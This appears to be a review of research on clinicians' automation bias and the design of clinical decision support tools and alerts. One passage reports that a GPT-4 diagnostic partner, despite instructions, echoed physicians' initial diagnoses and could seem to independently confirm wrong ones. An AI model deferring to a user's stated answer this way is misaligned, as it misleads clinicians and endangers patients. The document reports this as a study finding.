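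Clinicians can't judge whether they have followed wrong advice by how certain they feel. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* describes a study of difficult eye cases in which clinicians felt more confident and found the work less demanding after using a conversational AI. This was true even when the AI had led them from a right answer to a wrong one. In about a third of all cases, the result didn't justify their increased confidence.

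### Clinicians who keep their first opinion

Pathologists seem to follow wrong advice less often than these experiments suggest. Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 people who work in pathology, most with more than 15 years of experience, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. The participants worked alone first and then, at least two weeks later, with a real AI model. The model was highly accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest. In each round, participants had a 10-second countdown for half of the images.

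Rosbach and colleagues counted an answer as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%, the minimum for direct DNA sequencing. Participants crossed that line to agree with the AI in only 67 of the 560 assisted estimates. The change made a right answer wrong in 38 cases and a wrong answer right in 29. The 38 changes from right to wrong, or negative consultations, are about 7% of the assisted estimates, within the 6% to 11% range in the older studies.

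The rate among assessments with wrong advice must be higher. For example, if the AI had been on the wrong side of the cutoff for a quarter of the images, the rate would be 38 out of 140, or 27%. However, nobody repeated the task without AI. These estimates vary a lot between pathologists, and if one person's estimates also vary from week to week, some of the 38 changes would have happened anyway.

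Rosbach and colleagues conclude that participants seemed reluctant to accept suggestions that contradicted their first opinion, whether or not the AI was right. The participants' estimates still changed considerably. In a statistical model of the final estimate, the participant's first figure had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's had 0.44. Both findings can be true because someone can move almost halfway towards the AI's figure and remain on the same side of 25%.

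Negative consultations were equally common with and without time pressure from a countdown, at 19 of 280 assessments in each condition. But under time pressure, the weight given to the AI's advice rose from 0.41 to 0.48, and a separate measure of reliance also increased significantly (p = 0.017). Estimates in negative consultations were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without it. This suggests that errors were more serious under time pressure, though 19 cases per condition are too few to be sure. A countdown is also only a rough substitute for a long list of waiting cases.

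The AI brought estimates closer to the truth on average. The mean error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. But among the changes that crossed the 25% threshold to agree with the AI, more were for the worse than for the better. Whether the tool helped therefore depends on whether a laboratory needs the exact percentage or only which side of the threshold it falls on.

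Clinicians can also lose accuracy by sticking to their own opinion. Sánchez describes a trial in which 50 physicians worked through complex written cases, half of them with access to GPT-4. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, while the model alone scored 92%. Physicians with access would probably have scored higher if they had adopted more of its answers. Nobody tested why they didn't, but they may have written poor prompts or dismissed suggestions that contradicted their first impression.

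*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial with real patients in which physicians received a chatbot's assessment before a consultation. A classifier did barely better than chance at distinguishing these physicians' notes from those of physicians who hadn't received one. The two groups also didn't differ significantly in their diagnoses, the tests they ordered or their treatment plans. This is good evidence against wholesale copying, but weaker evidence about automation bias, because the analysis didn't isolate the cases in which the chatbot was wrong, and a few serious errors could disappear in an average.

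Research on AI explanations in general also has conflicting results. Ziadeh and Knoche categorised 37 studies of people analysing data with AI support and found contradictory results on whether experts in a field show automation bias at all, even among systems where the user's role was the same, to accept or reject one recommendation. They attributed many of the contradictions to poorly described tasks, tasks without a realistic context and too few tests with the intended users. An experienced pathologist estimating tumour cells and a volunteer judging an unfamiliar dataset may both see a single AI suggestion, but only the pathologist has a well-founded opinion to compare it with.

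### Problems the software does not flag

Most of these experiments test for commission errors, in which someone acts on wrong advice. Omission errors need a different test because there may be no advice to disagree with. Researchers have to include cases that the software misses and compare how often clinicians find the problem with and without the software.

In a test that Sánchez describes, ten breast-screening readers in the UK's National Health Service read 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI missed, their median sensitivity was 71% without AI and 39% with it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that eye-tracking showed readers looked at these cancers less often and for less time when they used AI. They seem to have taken the lack of a prompt to mean that they didn't need to search there.

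The 32-point drop applies only to cancers the AI misses. If the software marks 90 of 100 cancers, readers would lose about three of the other 10 because of the missing prompts. They would make up for this loss if the prompts raised their sensitivity on the 90 marked cancers by about four points. AI can therefore increase total detection, as it did in the MASAI trial, while making readers less likely to find the cancers it misses. MASAI's readers also looked at each exam before they saw any marks, which may have protected them from this effect. The 32-point figure is a rough estimate because the eye-tracking study had only ten readers and an unusually high share of errors.

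Whether omission or commission errors are more common seems to depend on the task. In one aviation experiment that Goddard reviewed, people missed 55% of the problems that the automation failed to report (omission errors) but never acted on a false report (a commission error). Two others found more commission errors than omission errors. In a study of software that marks suspicious areas on images, readers easily dismissed its false alarms because these looked different from the mistakes people make. When such software misses a cancer, there is no mark for the reader to assess.

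Computer-written text can contain both kinds of error. A draft reply to a patient might recommend the wrong dose, or it might answer the question correctly but fail to mention that the symptoms need urgent attention. To notice the omission, a clinician has to think about what the reply should contain.

The closest evidence in Goddard's review comes from a simulation in which nurses checked children's drug infusion orders that contained errors. They missed the error in 38 of 72 computer-generated orders and 29 of 72 handwritten ones, although they preferred the computer-generated version. The difference could be due to chance. If it is real, neat and complete documents may look more trustworthy than they are, which would be a serious problem for fluent drafts written by language models.

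### What written cases cannot show

Most of this evidence comes from written cases or stored images, where a mistake harms nobody, so participants may check less carefully than they would with a patient in front of them. But they also have fewer distractions than on a ward, and often more time. Automation bias could therefore be weaker or stronger in practice than in these studies.

The error rates are also artificially high. The suggestions were wrong on 30% of the test mammograms, and the language model was wrong on half of the cases in the group that received faulty advice. Researchers use high error rates because realistic ones would require far more cases. With a tool that is wrong 2% of the time, a clinician would have to assess 600 cases to encounter 12 errors.

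Frequent errors may also make people more careful. In some of the studies Goddard reviewed, people monitored a highly reliable system less well than one that failed more often, because they had come to trust it. Dratsch and colleagues tried to build such trust quickly with the first ten mammograms in their experiment, but a clinician may use a real tool for months before she sees a serious error. During that time she could become complacent, or learn which cases the tool handles badly. An experiment that lasts an afternoon can't show which is more likely, or whether long use weakens the skills she would need to notice an error.

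Studies often simplify the format of the advice. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomised evidence on language models in diagnosis comes from fixed written cases or structured tasks. In that study, physicians received suggestions during a spoken consultation, while they were still asking questions and forming hypotheses. The study found signs of overreliance, but the patients were simulated.

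Evidence from patients' actual treatment is scarce. *Black Box Warning* describes a study of ECGs in which the computer had wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong diagnosis in a quarter of cases, and in 10% of cases patients received unnecessary drugs to control heart rhythm or prevent clots. If clinicians corrected the rest, the correction rate d was about 75%, higher than most of the experiments would suggest. But a doctor who can read an ECG can check for atrial fibrillation on the tracing itself, and few newer tools give doctors anything as easy to check.

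## Which forms of clinician involvement catch more errors?

The number of a tool's errors that a clinician catches depends partly on how the tool involves her. It can withhold a prediction and notify her that it has done so, or do most of the work and have her correct it. It can also show its advice immediately, after a delay, or only after she commits to her own answer. Researchers have compared these designs almost entirely on written cases and stored images.

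### Telling the clinician that the AI defers

Simulations of deferral usually assume that clinicians decide the deferred cases as they would without the software. Jabbour and colleagues tested this assumption with 259 clinicians, mostly physicians, from hospitals in nine US states. As in the group's earlier study of biased models, the patients had acute respiratory failure. They could have any combination of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), or none of them. Each condition has its own treatment, so the clinicians made three yes-or-no treatment decisions per patient.

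Each clinician worked through nine cases based on real patients, the first three without AI. For the other six, the researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see an AI score for all three conditions. The other 134 used a version that withheld some scores and displayed a message that the model deferred to them. Three of these six cases included at least one prediction likely to mislead. Clinicians in the deferral group first had to confirm that a deferral did not indicate whether the patient had the condition, and that they should make their own assessment.

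The results for the conditions the AI got wrong were:

| | No AI | Wrong prediction shown | AI defers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment accuracy | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| False negatives (needed treatment not given) | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| False positives (unneeded treatment given) | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Wrong predictions lowered accuracy by 12 points, and deferral recovered 5 of them. The remaining 7-point gap could be due to chance, but the rise in false negatives was statistically significant. Deferral removed nearly all of the unneeded treatment that wrong predictions added, but none of the added undertreatment. The error rates don't add up exactly to the accuracy figures because each row comes from a separate statistical model.

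The value of deferral therefore depends on which error is worse. At the rates in the table, if half of the patients need the treatment, clinicians make about 36 errors per 100 decisions without AI, 48 when they see wrong predictions and 42 when the AI defers. Deferral thus prevents about half of the errors that wrong predictions add. If a missed treatment counts twice as much as an unneeded one, deferral prevents only about a third of the added harm. Jabbour and colleagues think undertreatment may be the more harmful error in acute respiratory failure.

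They offer two explanations. Clinicians may have taken a deferral to mean that the patient didn't have the condition, despite the instructions. They may also have given more thought to the conditions that still had a score. For example, if a breathless patient has both heart failure and pneumonia, the tool might give heart failure a high score but defer on pneumonia. Because heart failure already explains the breathlessness, the clinician may prescribe diuretics and leave out the antibiotics. Without AI, the clinician would have seen no score favouring either diagnosis.

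With a real tool, a deferral would often be evidence for a "yes", so reading it as a "no" would be a mistake. Tools usually defer when their estimate is close to the cutoff between "yes" and "no". If 8% of patients have COPD and the tool defers when its estimate is between 40% and 60%, a deferred patient is far more likely than average to have it.

The cases without AI always came first, so tiredness could explain part of the rise in undertreatment. False negatives rose almost equally in both AI groups, which fits that explanation. But if clinicians chose fewer treatments as they tired, they should also have chosen fewer unneeded ones, and the false positive rate didn't fall below its starting level.

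Experience with decision support tools may help. False negatives rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used such a tool in practice and by only 2 points among those who had. Jabbour and colleagues didn't test this difference for significance, and the experienced group was older and included more physicians. Withholding all of a patient's scores when the tool defers on one of them may also help. In an earlier wildlife-conservation experiment that Jabbour and colleagues cite, people saw either all of the AI's output or none of it, and deferral reduced the harm from wrong predictions. Nobody seems to have compared withholding all of the scores with withholding only the deferred ones among clinicians.

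### A deferral mechanism that knew the answers

The researchers in this experiment used the patients' known diagnoses to decide which of the tool's predictions to withhold, so the tool deferred whenever it was wrong. They withheld 28 of 135 predictions. These were all the wrong ones, plus a few correct ones they included because no real mechanism would be perfect.

This was a sensible way to isolate the clinicians' reaction. The extra undertreatment can't be blamed on an algorithm that deferred on the wrong cases. But it also means that the accuracy figures are close to a best case. A hospital's tool has to guess when it is wrong, usually from its own confidence, and it will show some confident errors. If it recognised 60% of its wrong predictions and showed the other 40%, accuracy on those conditions would be about

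0.6 × 55% + 0.4 × 50% = 53%,

a recovery of 3 points instead of 5. It would also withhold more right predictions, and clinicians would lose the benefit of seeing them.

A simulation that ignored the clinicians' reaction to the deferral would have predicted a full recovery to 62%.

Deferral added little time to the survey. The median clinician took 20 minutes with deferral and 19 with every score shown, and the deferral group had an extra question to answer. Clinicians rated the cases as slightly harder when the AI deferred. The experiment was an online survey, so it did not test how clinicians respond to a deferral when they are responsible for a real patient.

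### Who answers first

A clinician who sees the AI's advice first may anchor on it. If she answers first, she can compare her own opinion with the advice, but she may be reluctant to change her answer.

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) compared the two orders with 19 veterinary radiologists at the pet healthcare company Mars. Each radiologist examined X-rays of 40 dogs and decided which of 33 findings were present. Eleven saw the AI's results together with the X-ray. The other eight recorded a provisional answer for every finding, then saw the AI's results and could revise their answers.

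Radiologists who saw the AI's output from the start agreed with it more, reporting 71% of the findings it flagged, compared with 65% in the group that answered before seeing it. The order made almost no difference for critical findings that need immediate care (67% and 65%), perhaps because radiologists look for those carefully anyway.

For findings that experts rarely disagree on, Fogliato and colleagues separated cases where the AI was right from cases where it was wrong. Each finding is a yes or a no, so these figures give d and f in the review formula. The last column assumes that the AI is wrong on 60 of 1,000 findings, roughly its overall error rate in the study.

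| Order | AI's errors caught (d) | Right outputs rejected (f) | Errors left per 1,000 findings (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI shown from the start | 62% | 4% | 60 |
| Radiologist answers first | 66% | 6% | 77 |

Clinicians who answer first catch two or three more of the AI's errors but reject about 19 more of its correct outputs. At these rates, answering first would reduce total errors only if the AI were wrong on more than a third of findings. The percentages are rounded and the groups were small, so the true threshold could be very different.

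The radiologists who answered first made little use of the AI. They changed only 70 of their 10,560 provisional answers, and kept their own answer in about 95% of the cases where the AI disagreed. They found its help useful for 17% of the images, compared with 36% in the group that saw the AI from the start. They also gave it much lower ratings for speed, although they took about as long per image as the other group, averaging 191 seconds to the other group's 189.

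Seeing the AI first also had an unexpected benefit. When radiologists in that group reported a finding the AI hadn't flagged, they said they would ask a colleague about it in 11% of cases, compared with 6% in the other group. They seem to have treated disagreement as a reason to get another opinion, which can also catch errors. The radiologists knew their answers wouldn't affect the dogs' treatment, and they had only one image and no history for each dog.

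### The same question with a language model

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tested the two orders with 70 American physicians and a version of GPT-4 instructed to act as a diagnostic partner. The physicians had an hour to complete up to six written cases based on real patients. In one group, the AI gave its diagnoses and proposed next steps before the physician answered. In the other, physicians answered first, using ordinary resources such as medical databases, and then saw the AI's analysis. The AI also compared both opinions and critiqued each diagnosis.

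Physicians scored 85% when they used the AI first and 82% when they answered first. Their scores averaged 75% before they saw the AI. The difference between the two orders could easily be chance, and the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about 10 points. The AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16) on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that matter most for treatment.

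These scores don't measure how many of the AI's errors the physicians caught. The AI alone averaged 87%, well above the physicians' unassisted score, so following it more closely would probably have raised their scores. Among physicians who answered before seeing the AI's analysis, the score for diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after they saw it and fell in 12. A weaker model, or cases chosen because the model gets them wrong, could reverse the ranking.

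Answering first took 688 seconds per case compared with 631, a difference that wasn't significant. Six physicians in the answer-first group hadn't followed the instructions, for example by giving the AI only the case and not their own answers. Excluding them raised the group's average to 723 seconds, about a minute and a half longer per case than the 631 seconds without answering first.

Letting the physician go first also influenced the AI. In a sample of cases, its list of diagnoses included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when it had received them, but only 3% when it had not. This happened even though the system was instructed to analyse the case before considering the physician's answer, according to *From Tool to Teammate* (2025), the preprint of the trial. The AI could therefore appear to independently confirm a physician's wrong diagnosis.

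Once a clinician shares a diagnosis or a plan with a model, its later advice can change for the better or for the worse. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) examines this effect in eight models, using published case records from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. A developer could avoid the problem by having the model analyse the case before it receives the clinician's answer, instead of asking it to ignore an answer it already has. This would add computing time but no work for the clinician.

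Other comparisons don't show which order is better. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* cites a meta-analysis of 52 studies of clinicians working with AI, which found that considering the AI's output alongside the clinician's own assessment worked better than passing the case from one to the other. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), junior specialists made a diagnosis before they saw the AI's suggestions, while residents used the AI as they worked. The two groups had different training, so a difference between them can't be attributed to the order alone.

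The evidence slightly favours showing the advice first when the tool is right much more often than its users. Having the clinician answer first makes more sense when the tool's accuracy is unknown or has recently dropped, because that answer also provides an independent check on the tool.

### How much to fill in beforehand

A tool can suggest answers for clinicians to choose from, or fill in the answers for them to correct. Filling in the answers saves more effort, but it also draws clinicians' attention to what the tool has entered.

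*Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making* (Levy, Agrawal and colleagues, 2021) tested both designs with 18 people with clinical training, 14 of whom were still medical students. They had to mark every clinical term in a doctor's notes and match it to one of more than 400,000 standard concepts. This is difficult because doctors use so much shorthand, such as "MS", which can mean multiple sclerosis or mitral stenosis (a narrowed heart valve).

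In the first stage, the participants found the terms themselves. The tool then showed most participants ten possible labels for each term, and they could search for others. Suggested labels cut the median time per term from six seconds to three, and participants were good at noticing when the right label was missing. They searched further for only 17% of terms when it was on the list, but for 85% when it was not.

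Participants did worse when the tool failed unexpectedly. For one group, the researchers removed the right label from some terms that the tool normally handled well. This group searched further for 73% of those terms but correctly labelled only 53%, compared with 76% in the other groups. Some settled for a related label, such as "ultrasonography" for an ultrasound scan of the heart. They had learned which terms the tool usually got right, so they were less careful with them.

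In the second stage, most participants received notes in which the tool had already marked and labelled about three-quarters of the terms. They accepted more than 99% of the entries that were entirely right, which corresponds to an f of less than 1%. When a label was wrong, the median participant accepted it 17% of the time, which corresponds to a d of 83%. Participants kept about a third of the entries that shouldn't have been there at all, such as the word "sister". Flagging some labels as low-confidence made no noticeable difference.

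Participants who received pre-filled notes marked 58% of the terms that the tool had left blank, compared with 74% for those who started from unmarked notes. Only three people started from unmarked notes, but participants' own earlier results support the finding. Those with pre-filled notes found 12% fewer of the harder terms on average than they had in the first stage, while the other group found 4% more. The participants with pre-filled notes were unaware of their decline, and all of them said that the pre-filled answers made it easier to find the remaining terms.

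Pre-filling still slightly increased the total number of terms participants labelled correctly, because the tool labelled some that people miss. Whether it is worth using depends on which terms the tool leaves blank. Levy and colleagues point out that software handles common terms easily but misses rarer terms and procedures. With a pre-filled order set, a doctor could similarly correct a wrong dose but not notice that a drug is missing.

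The time saved was small too. A right entry saved about two seconds and a wrong label cost about five. If 81% of entries are right, as in this study, the average saving is

0.81 × 2 − 0.19 × 5 ≈ 0.7 seconds per entry,

and it disappears if fewer than about 71% are right. The fastest participants also tended to make the most errors.

Levy and colleagues suggest hiding the pre-filled answers during a first pass, then having a second person add any that are missing. People would then keep looking for unmarked terms, but most of the saving from pre-filling would be lost. The study took place outside clinical work, and nobody's care depended on the answers.

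In a more recent experiment on a much harder task, *An auditable conditional-strategy framework for open-ended decision-making in complex lung cancer* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), 250 physicians wrote treatment strategies without help, with retrieved reference material, or with a strategy drafted by software. Specialists had listed in advance what a good strategy for each case should include. Strategies scored 53 out of 100 without help, 61 with references and 66 with the draft.

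A full draft therefore made the physicians' strategies more complete. But the score doesn't measure how many errors in the drafts they corrected, or whether they noticed options the software had left out. The software's own strategies scored 19 points higher than those of physicians who used it, so the physicians didn't copy everything. The evaluation used past cases and didn't establish the effect on workload. Its authors included staff of the company that makes the software.

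### Forced commitments and pauses

Designers can also slow clinicians down on purpose, a technique researchers call cognitive forcing. A tool might require clinicians to record an answer before it shows its own, display advice only when they ask for it, or make them wait while the advice appears to load. The aim is to get them to think about the case before they see the tool's advice.

In the earlier research that Fogliato and colleagues review, such designs improved performance and made people rely less on AI, but decisions took longer. In a 2021 experiment by Zana Buçinca and colleagues, people who had to answer first followed wrong advice less often. In two other experiments, recording a first answer made little or no difference. Most of the participants were not experts in the task. The designs also reduced people's trust in the AI and their willingness to work with it.

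The veterinary radiologists had similar complaints. Those who had to answer before seeing the tool's results rated their willingness to use it in daily work at 3.2 out of 7, compared with 4.2 for those who saw the results from the start. The group was small, so this difference could be due to chance. Fogliato and colleagues suspect the extra step itself was the problem, because it made radiologists reopen a case they had just finished.

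A tool can reduce this burden by interrupting only when the clinician and the AI disagree. Liu and Wu (2026), in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, tried this with 96 physicians in a simulated setting. Each physician diagnosed ten written cases. After each diagnosis, they saw advice from GPT-5.2 and could revise their answer. The researchers randomly divided the physicians into four groups, which differed only in what the software displayed about responsibility.

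| What the software told physicians about responsibility | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing specific (control group) | 59% |
| The physician is fully responsible | 60% |
| The physician and the AI's developers share responsibility equally | 50% |
| A reminder of responsibility when physician and AI disagree | 72% |

The reminder raised accuracy by 12.5 percentage points compared with the control group (95% confidence interval 4.3 to 20.7), or about one more correct diagnosis in every eight cases. Telling physicians that they were fully responsible had almost no effect. All four groups had committed to a first diagnosis, so that alone can't explain the gain.

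The reason for the gain is less clear. Physicians who received the reminder changed their diagnoses more often than the control group, but so did those told that responsibility was shared, whose accuracy was the lowest. The reminder may have led physicians to judge the advice on its merits. However, Liu and Wu measured overall accuracy, not how often physicians rejected wrong advice, so the whole improvement could have come from accepting more correct advice. They registered the trial with a clinical registry only afterwards, although they had specified their outcomes and analyses elsewhere before collecting data.

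A reminder that appears only when the physician and the AI disagree can't catch a mistake they both make. It also won't appear if the clinician sees the AI's advice first and adopts a wrong suggestion, because the two then agree. Fogliato and colleagues suggest asking radiologists to write down their reasons when they reject a confident AI result on a critical finding. This might prevent some careless rejections, but it adds work for clinicians who catch an AI error and not for those who miss one.

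The time a tool adds depends mostly on how often it interrupts. Pausing for 30 seconds on each of 1,000 cases adds more than eight hours, while pausing only on 100 cases where the clinician and the software disagree adds 50 minutes. The clinician still has to record a first answer for every case so that the software can detect disagreements. Liu and Wu reported no timings. Physicians who received the reminder rated the task as less mentally demanding than the control group did, but Liu and Wu warn that people may start to ignore the reminder after seeing it many times.

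In *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) could combine only three studies to estimate how such collaboration affects working time. On average, the collaboration made no difference, but the confidence interval ran from about four minutes saved to five minutes added. They call for trials at several hospitals as part of clinicians' normal work.

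Radiologists in the MASAI breast screening trial have already used one of these designs with real patients, reading each mammogram before they saw the AI's marks. But the trial didn't vary this order, so we can't tell how much it contributed to the results. A screening programme could measure this by randomly showing the marks either immediately or after the first reading, then comparing recalls, reading times and the cancers that radiologists found without a mark.

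## Do interruptions make clinicians act on advice?

In most of the experiments described so far, participants had agreed to look at the tool's advice. A clinician at work may never notice the advice, or may dismiss it with a click because she is in the middle of something else. Designers can make it harder to ignore. Suppose a doctor prescribes an antibiotic that interacts with warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots and can cause serious bleeding. The software could deliver its warning in five ways, from the least to the most forceful:

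| Form of delivery | What the doctor sees | What she must do to carry on |
|---|---|---|
| Score in the record | A bleeding risk on another screen | Nothing |
| Passive notice | An icon or a line of text beside the order | Nothing |
| Interruptive alert | A pop-up over the order | Dismiss it |
| Alert that requires a reason | A pop-up with a field to fill in | Give a reason |
| Hard stop | A blocked order | Change the order or get someone to release it |

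For *Interruptive Versus Noninterruptive Clinical Decision Support* (2019), Blecker, Pandya and colleagues built two versions of a tool that recommends a drug for hospital patients with heart failure. One interrupts clinicians while they enter orders, and the other lists the recommendation in a sidebar.

Each step down the table makes advice harder to ignore without making it easier to act on. Some pop-ups also make it easier to act on. *Medication safety alert fatigue may be reduced via interaction design* (Hussain, Reynolds and Zheng, 2019) describes alerts with a button that lowers the dose, so the doctor doesn't have to write a new order.

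### Most alerts for rare conditions are false

Suppose a tool checks 1,000 patients for a condition that 2% of them have, with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. It raises 16 correct alerts for the 20 patients with the condition and 98 false ones for the other 980. The positive predictive value is

16 / (16 + 98) = 14%.

The sepsis tool in the first section had the same sensitivity and specificity, but about 30% of its flags were right because 5% of the patients had sepsis. Better sensitivity would hardly help here, since only 17% of alerts would be right even if the tool found all 20 patients. For half of the alerts to be right at the original sensitivity, the specificity would have to rise from 90% to 98.4%.

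If a clinician takes two minutes to check each alert, she spends about 14 minutes for every real case she finds. That is a good use of time if the condition is deadly and treatable, but she may have many tools that send such alerts. Hussain and colleagues define alert fatigue as what happens when users get so many irrelevant alerts that they override them by habit. She may then dismiss the 16 correct alerts along with the 98 false ones.

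### What an override rate measures

Physicians override about 90% to 96% of alerts, according to studies cited in *Machine Learning Approach to Reduce Alert Fatigue* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020). A high override rate can be appropriate, since a clinician who judged all 114 alerts in the example perfectly would override 86% of them. If she overrode 90%, she would accept about 11 alerts and miss at least 5 of the 16 real cases. She could also miss all 16 at the same override rate.

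An override can be reasonable even when the alert is right. The doctor may know about the interaction with warfarin, consider the antibiotic necessary and plan extra blood tests. But those tests may not happen. Hussain and colleagues cite a study that found evidence of monitoring in only 36% of cases where prescribers had said they would monitor the patient.

The rate also depends on how researchers count. Some count clicks on the button that accepts the advice, while others search the patient's record for a change in the prescription. A doctor who dismisses the pop-up and lowers the dose an hour later has overridden the alert by the first method and accepted it by the second. Hussain and colleagues found three studies that used both methods:

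| Study | Accepted, counting clicks | Accepted, checking the record |
|---|---|---|
| Woods and colleagues | 26% | 41% |
| Slight and colleagues | 40% | 66% |
| McCoy and colleagues | 18% | 47% |

In the last study, the override rate was either 82% or 53%, depending on how it was measured. Checking the record is probably the better method, though it may credit the alert with changes the doctor would have made anyway.

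Hussain and colleagues also compared alert designs across the 22 studies that had checked the record. Prescribers accepted advice least often when it interrupted them with a pop-up. Ranking alerts by risk, adding shortcuts and requiring a reason for an override didn't appear to help. Only matching alerts to clinical roles appeared to help, for example by sending some to pharmacists. A pharmacist can discard the irrelevant alerts and phone the doctor about the others, but still has to read them all. The designs were used in different hospitals with different alerts, so the comparison can't establish that design caused the differences in acceptance.

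### Pop-ups compared with passive notices

The low acceptance of pop-ups doesn't mean that passive notices work better, because most of the alternatives in the review's main comparison went to pharmacists or reached prescribers by fax or post. *Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening* (Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial that directly compared a pop-up with a passive notice at American neurology clinics where patients weren't routinely asked about suicide.

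The software used data already in the record to estimate each patient's risk of attempting suicide within 30 days. When the risk was 2% or more, it randomly selected one of two ways to alert the clinician. In 289 visits, a pop-up appeared with an icon in the patient's summary panel. In the other 307, only the icon and the words "elevated suicide risk score" appeared, and the clinician had to hover over them to open the same message.

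| | Pop-up | Passive notice |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician chose to assess the patient's suicide risk | 42% | 4% |
| Clinician documented an assessment | 22% | 4% |

The pop-up had a large effect, but nearly half of the clinicians who clicked that they would assess the patient didn't document an assessment. Some may have asked the patient without recording it, and others may have clicked just to dismiss the pop-up or run out of time. The second row is the safer measure of what clinicians did, and it still favours the pop-up by about six to one.

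The passive icon may have had no effect. A year earlier, when clinicians in the same clinics received no notices, they documented an assessment in 8% of visits by patients with similar predicted risk. The software randomised visits rather than clinicians, so the same neurologist could receive both the icon and the pop-up and may have learned to wait for the pop-up. Clinicians might therefore respond to the icon more often if it were the only notice their clinic used.

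It is unknown whether the pop-up protected patients. The model predicted an average risk of a little over 3%, or about 19 suicide attempts among the 561 patients, but Walsh and colleagues found no documented attempts in either group within 30 days. The model may have overestimated the risk in these clinics, or the hospital's records may have missed attempts that patients didn't report.

### Hard stops

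A hard stop changes behaviour more reliably, but it also blocks appropriate orders. In a randomised trial that Brian Strom and colleagues published in 2010, the software blocked most orders that combined warfarin with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. Prescribers dropped the order in 57% of cases, compared with 14% under usual practice. The researchers ended the trial early because the block had delayed treatment for four patients, two who needed the antibiotic and two who needed warfarin.

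Hussain and colleagues note that hard stops have kept other patients from getting potentially life-saving treatment in time. A doctor can dismiss a false pop-up in a few seconds, but a false hard stop can make the patient miss a dose. At the 14% positive predictive value calculated above, a hospital would block about six appropriate orders for every dangerous one. Hard stops therefore make sense only for orders that are almost never right, and even then someone has to be available to approve exceptions quickly.

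### Accurate alerts for kidney injury

Acute kidney injury is a sudden loss of kidney function. Software can detect it from a rise in creatinine, a waste product that the kidneys remove from the blood. Doctors define the condition largely by that rise, so few alerts for it should be false, which makes them a good test of whether accurate alerts improve care.

The first randomised trial, at the University of Pennsylvania, found no benefit from alerts. According to *For Whom the Bell Tolls*, a review for specialists in children's kidney disease, 1,201 patients triggered alerts and 1,192 received usual care. The two groups did not differ in a combined measure of worsening kidney function, dialysis and death. Alerts also didn't lead doctors to consult kidney specialists more often or prescribe fewer drugs that can harm the kidneys.

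Wilson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury*, tested a pop-up with 6,030 patients in six American hospitals. Within 14 days, 21.3% of patients in the alert group and 20.9% in the usual-care group had got worse, needed dialysis or died, according to the NHS's summary of the same title. Physician's Weekly reports slightly more urine tests, creatinine measurements and documentation with the alert. It also reports that at the two non-teaching hospitals, 15.6% of patients with an alert died, compared with 8.6% of those without one. This subgroup difference may be due to chance, and the small changes in care don't clearly explain it, but it is a reason to test an alert before assuming it is harmless.

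*Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2024) combined 13 studies, six of them randomised, with a total of 41,837 patients.

| Outcome per 1,000 patients | Without alerts | With alerts | Risk ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 167 | 161 | 0.96 (0.89 to 1.03) |
| Progression of the injury | 190 | 173 | 0.91 (0.84 to 0.99) |
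| Dialysis | 59 | 68 | 1.16 (1.05 to 1.28) |
| Consultation with a kidney specialist | 135 | 196 | 1.45 (1.04 to 2.02) |
| Use of anti-inflammatory painkillers that can harm the kidneys | 71 | 53 | 0.75 (0.59 to 0.95) |

Doctors seem to act on these alerts, but their patients don't clearly live longer. The increase in dialysis could mean doctors treated serious cases sooner or some patients had dialysis they didn't need. The evidence that alerts slow the injury is weaker than the table suggests, because randomised and non-randomised studies gave significantly different results. *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults* reports improved outcomes in seven of ten earlier non-randomised studies, while three randomised trials found less benefit and possible harm. Hospitals that install alerts may improve their kidney care in other ways at the same time.

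### Telling clinicians what to do

A doctor alerted to a patient's kidney injury still has to decide what to do. Chen and colleagues found that progression of kidney injury fell more in studies where the alert came with recommendations or a set of care measures (risk ratio 0.85). *EHR alerts flag acute kidney injury and avert progression* (Zoler, 2022) reports on a later trial of more than 5,000 patients in which the advice was more specific. The alerts identified patients with kidney injury who were taking drugs that could worsen it. Doctors stopped significantly more of these drugs, but outcomes improved only in a subgroup of patients.

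The studies of nausea after surgery support the same idea. Anaesthetists benefited more when a predicted risk came with a treatment recommendation than when they saw the risk alone. Kappen and colleagues' explanation is that physicians doing routine work mostly recognise a familiar kind of patient and know what usually follows, instead of calculating. An anaesthetist can't tell from a risk of 60% whether to give one, two or three preventive drugs, and she has to fit the number into everything else she knows about the patient. Kappen and colleagues compare the tool to a native speaker addressing someone who is still learning the language, because a correct message can still take a lot of effort to understand.

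The group compared recommendations with risk estimates alone over a series of studies, so other changes between studies may explain part of the recommendations' advantage. A wrong recommendation is also easier to follow than a wrong risk estimate, because with only an estimate the anaesthetist must still choose the treatment.

### Filtering alerts by machine learning

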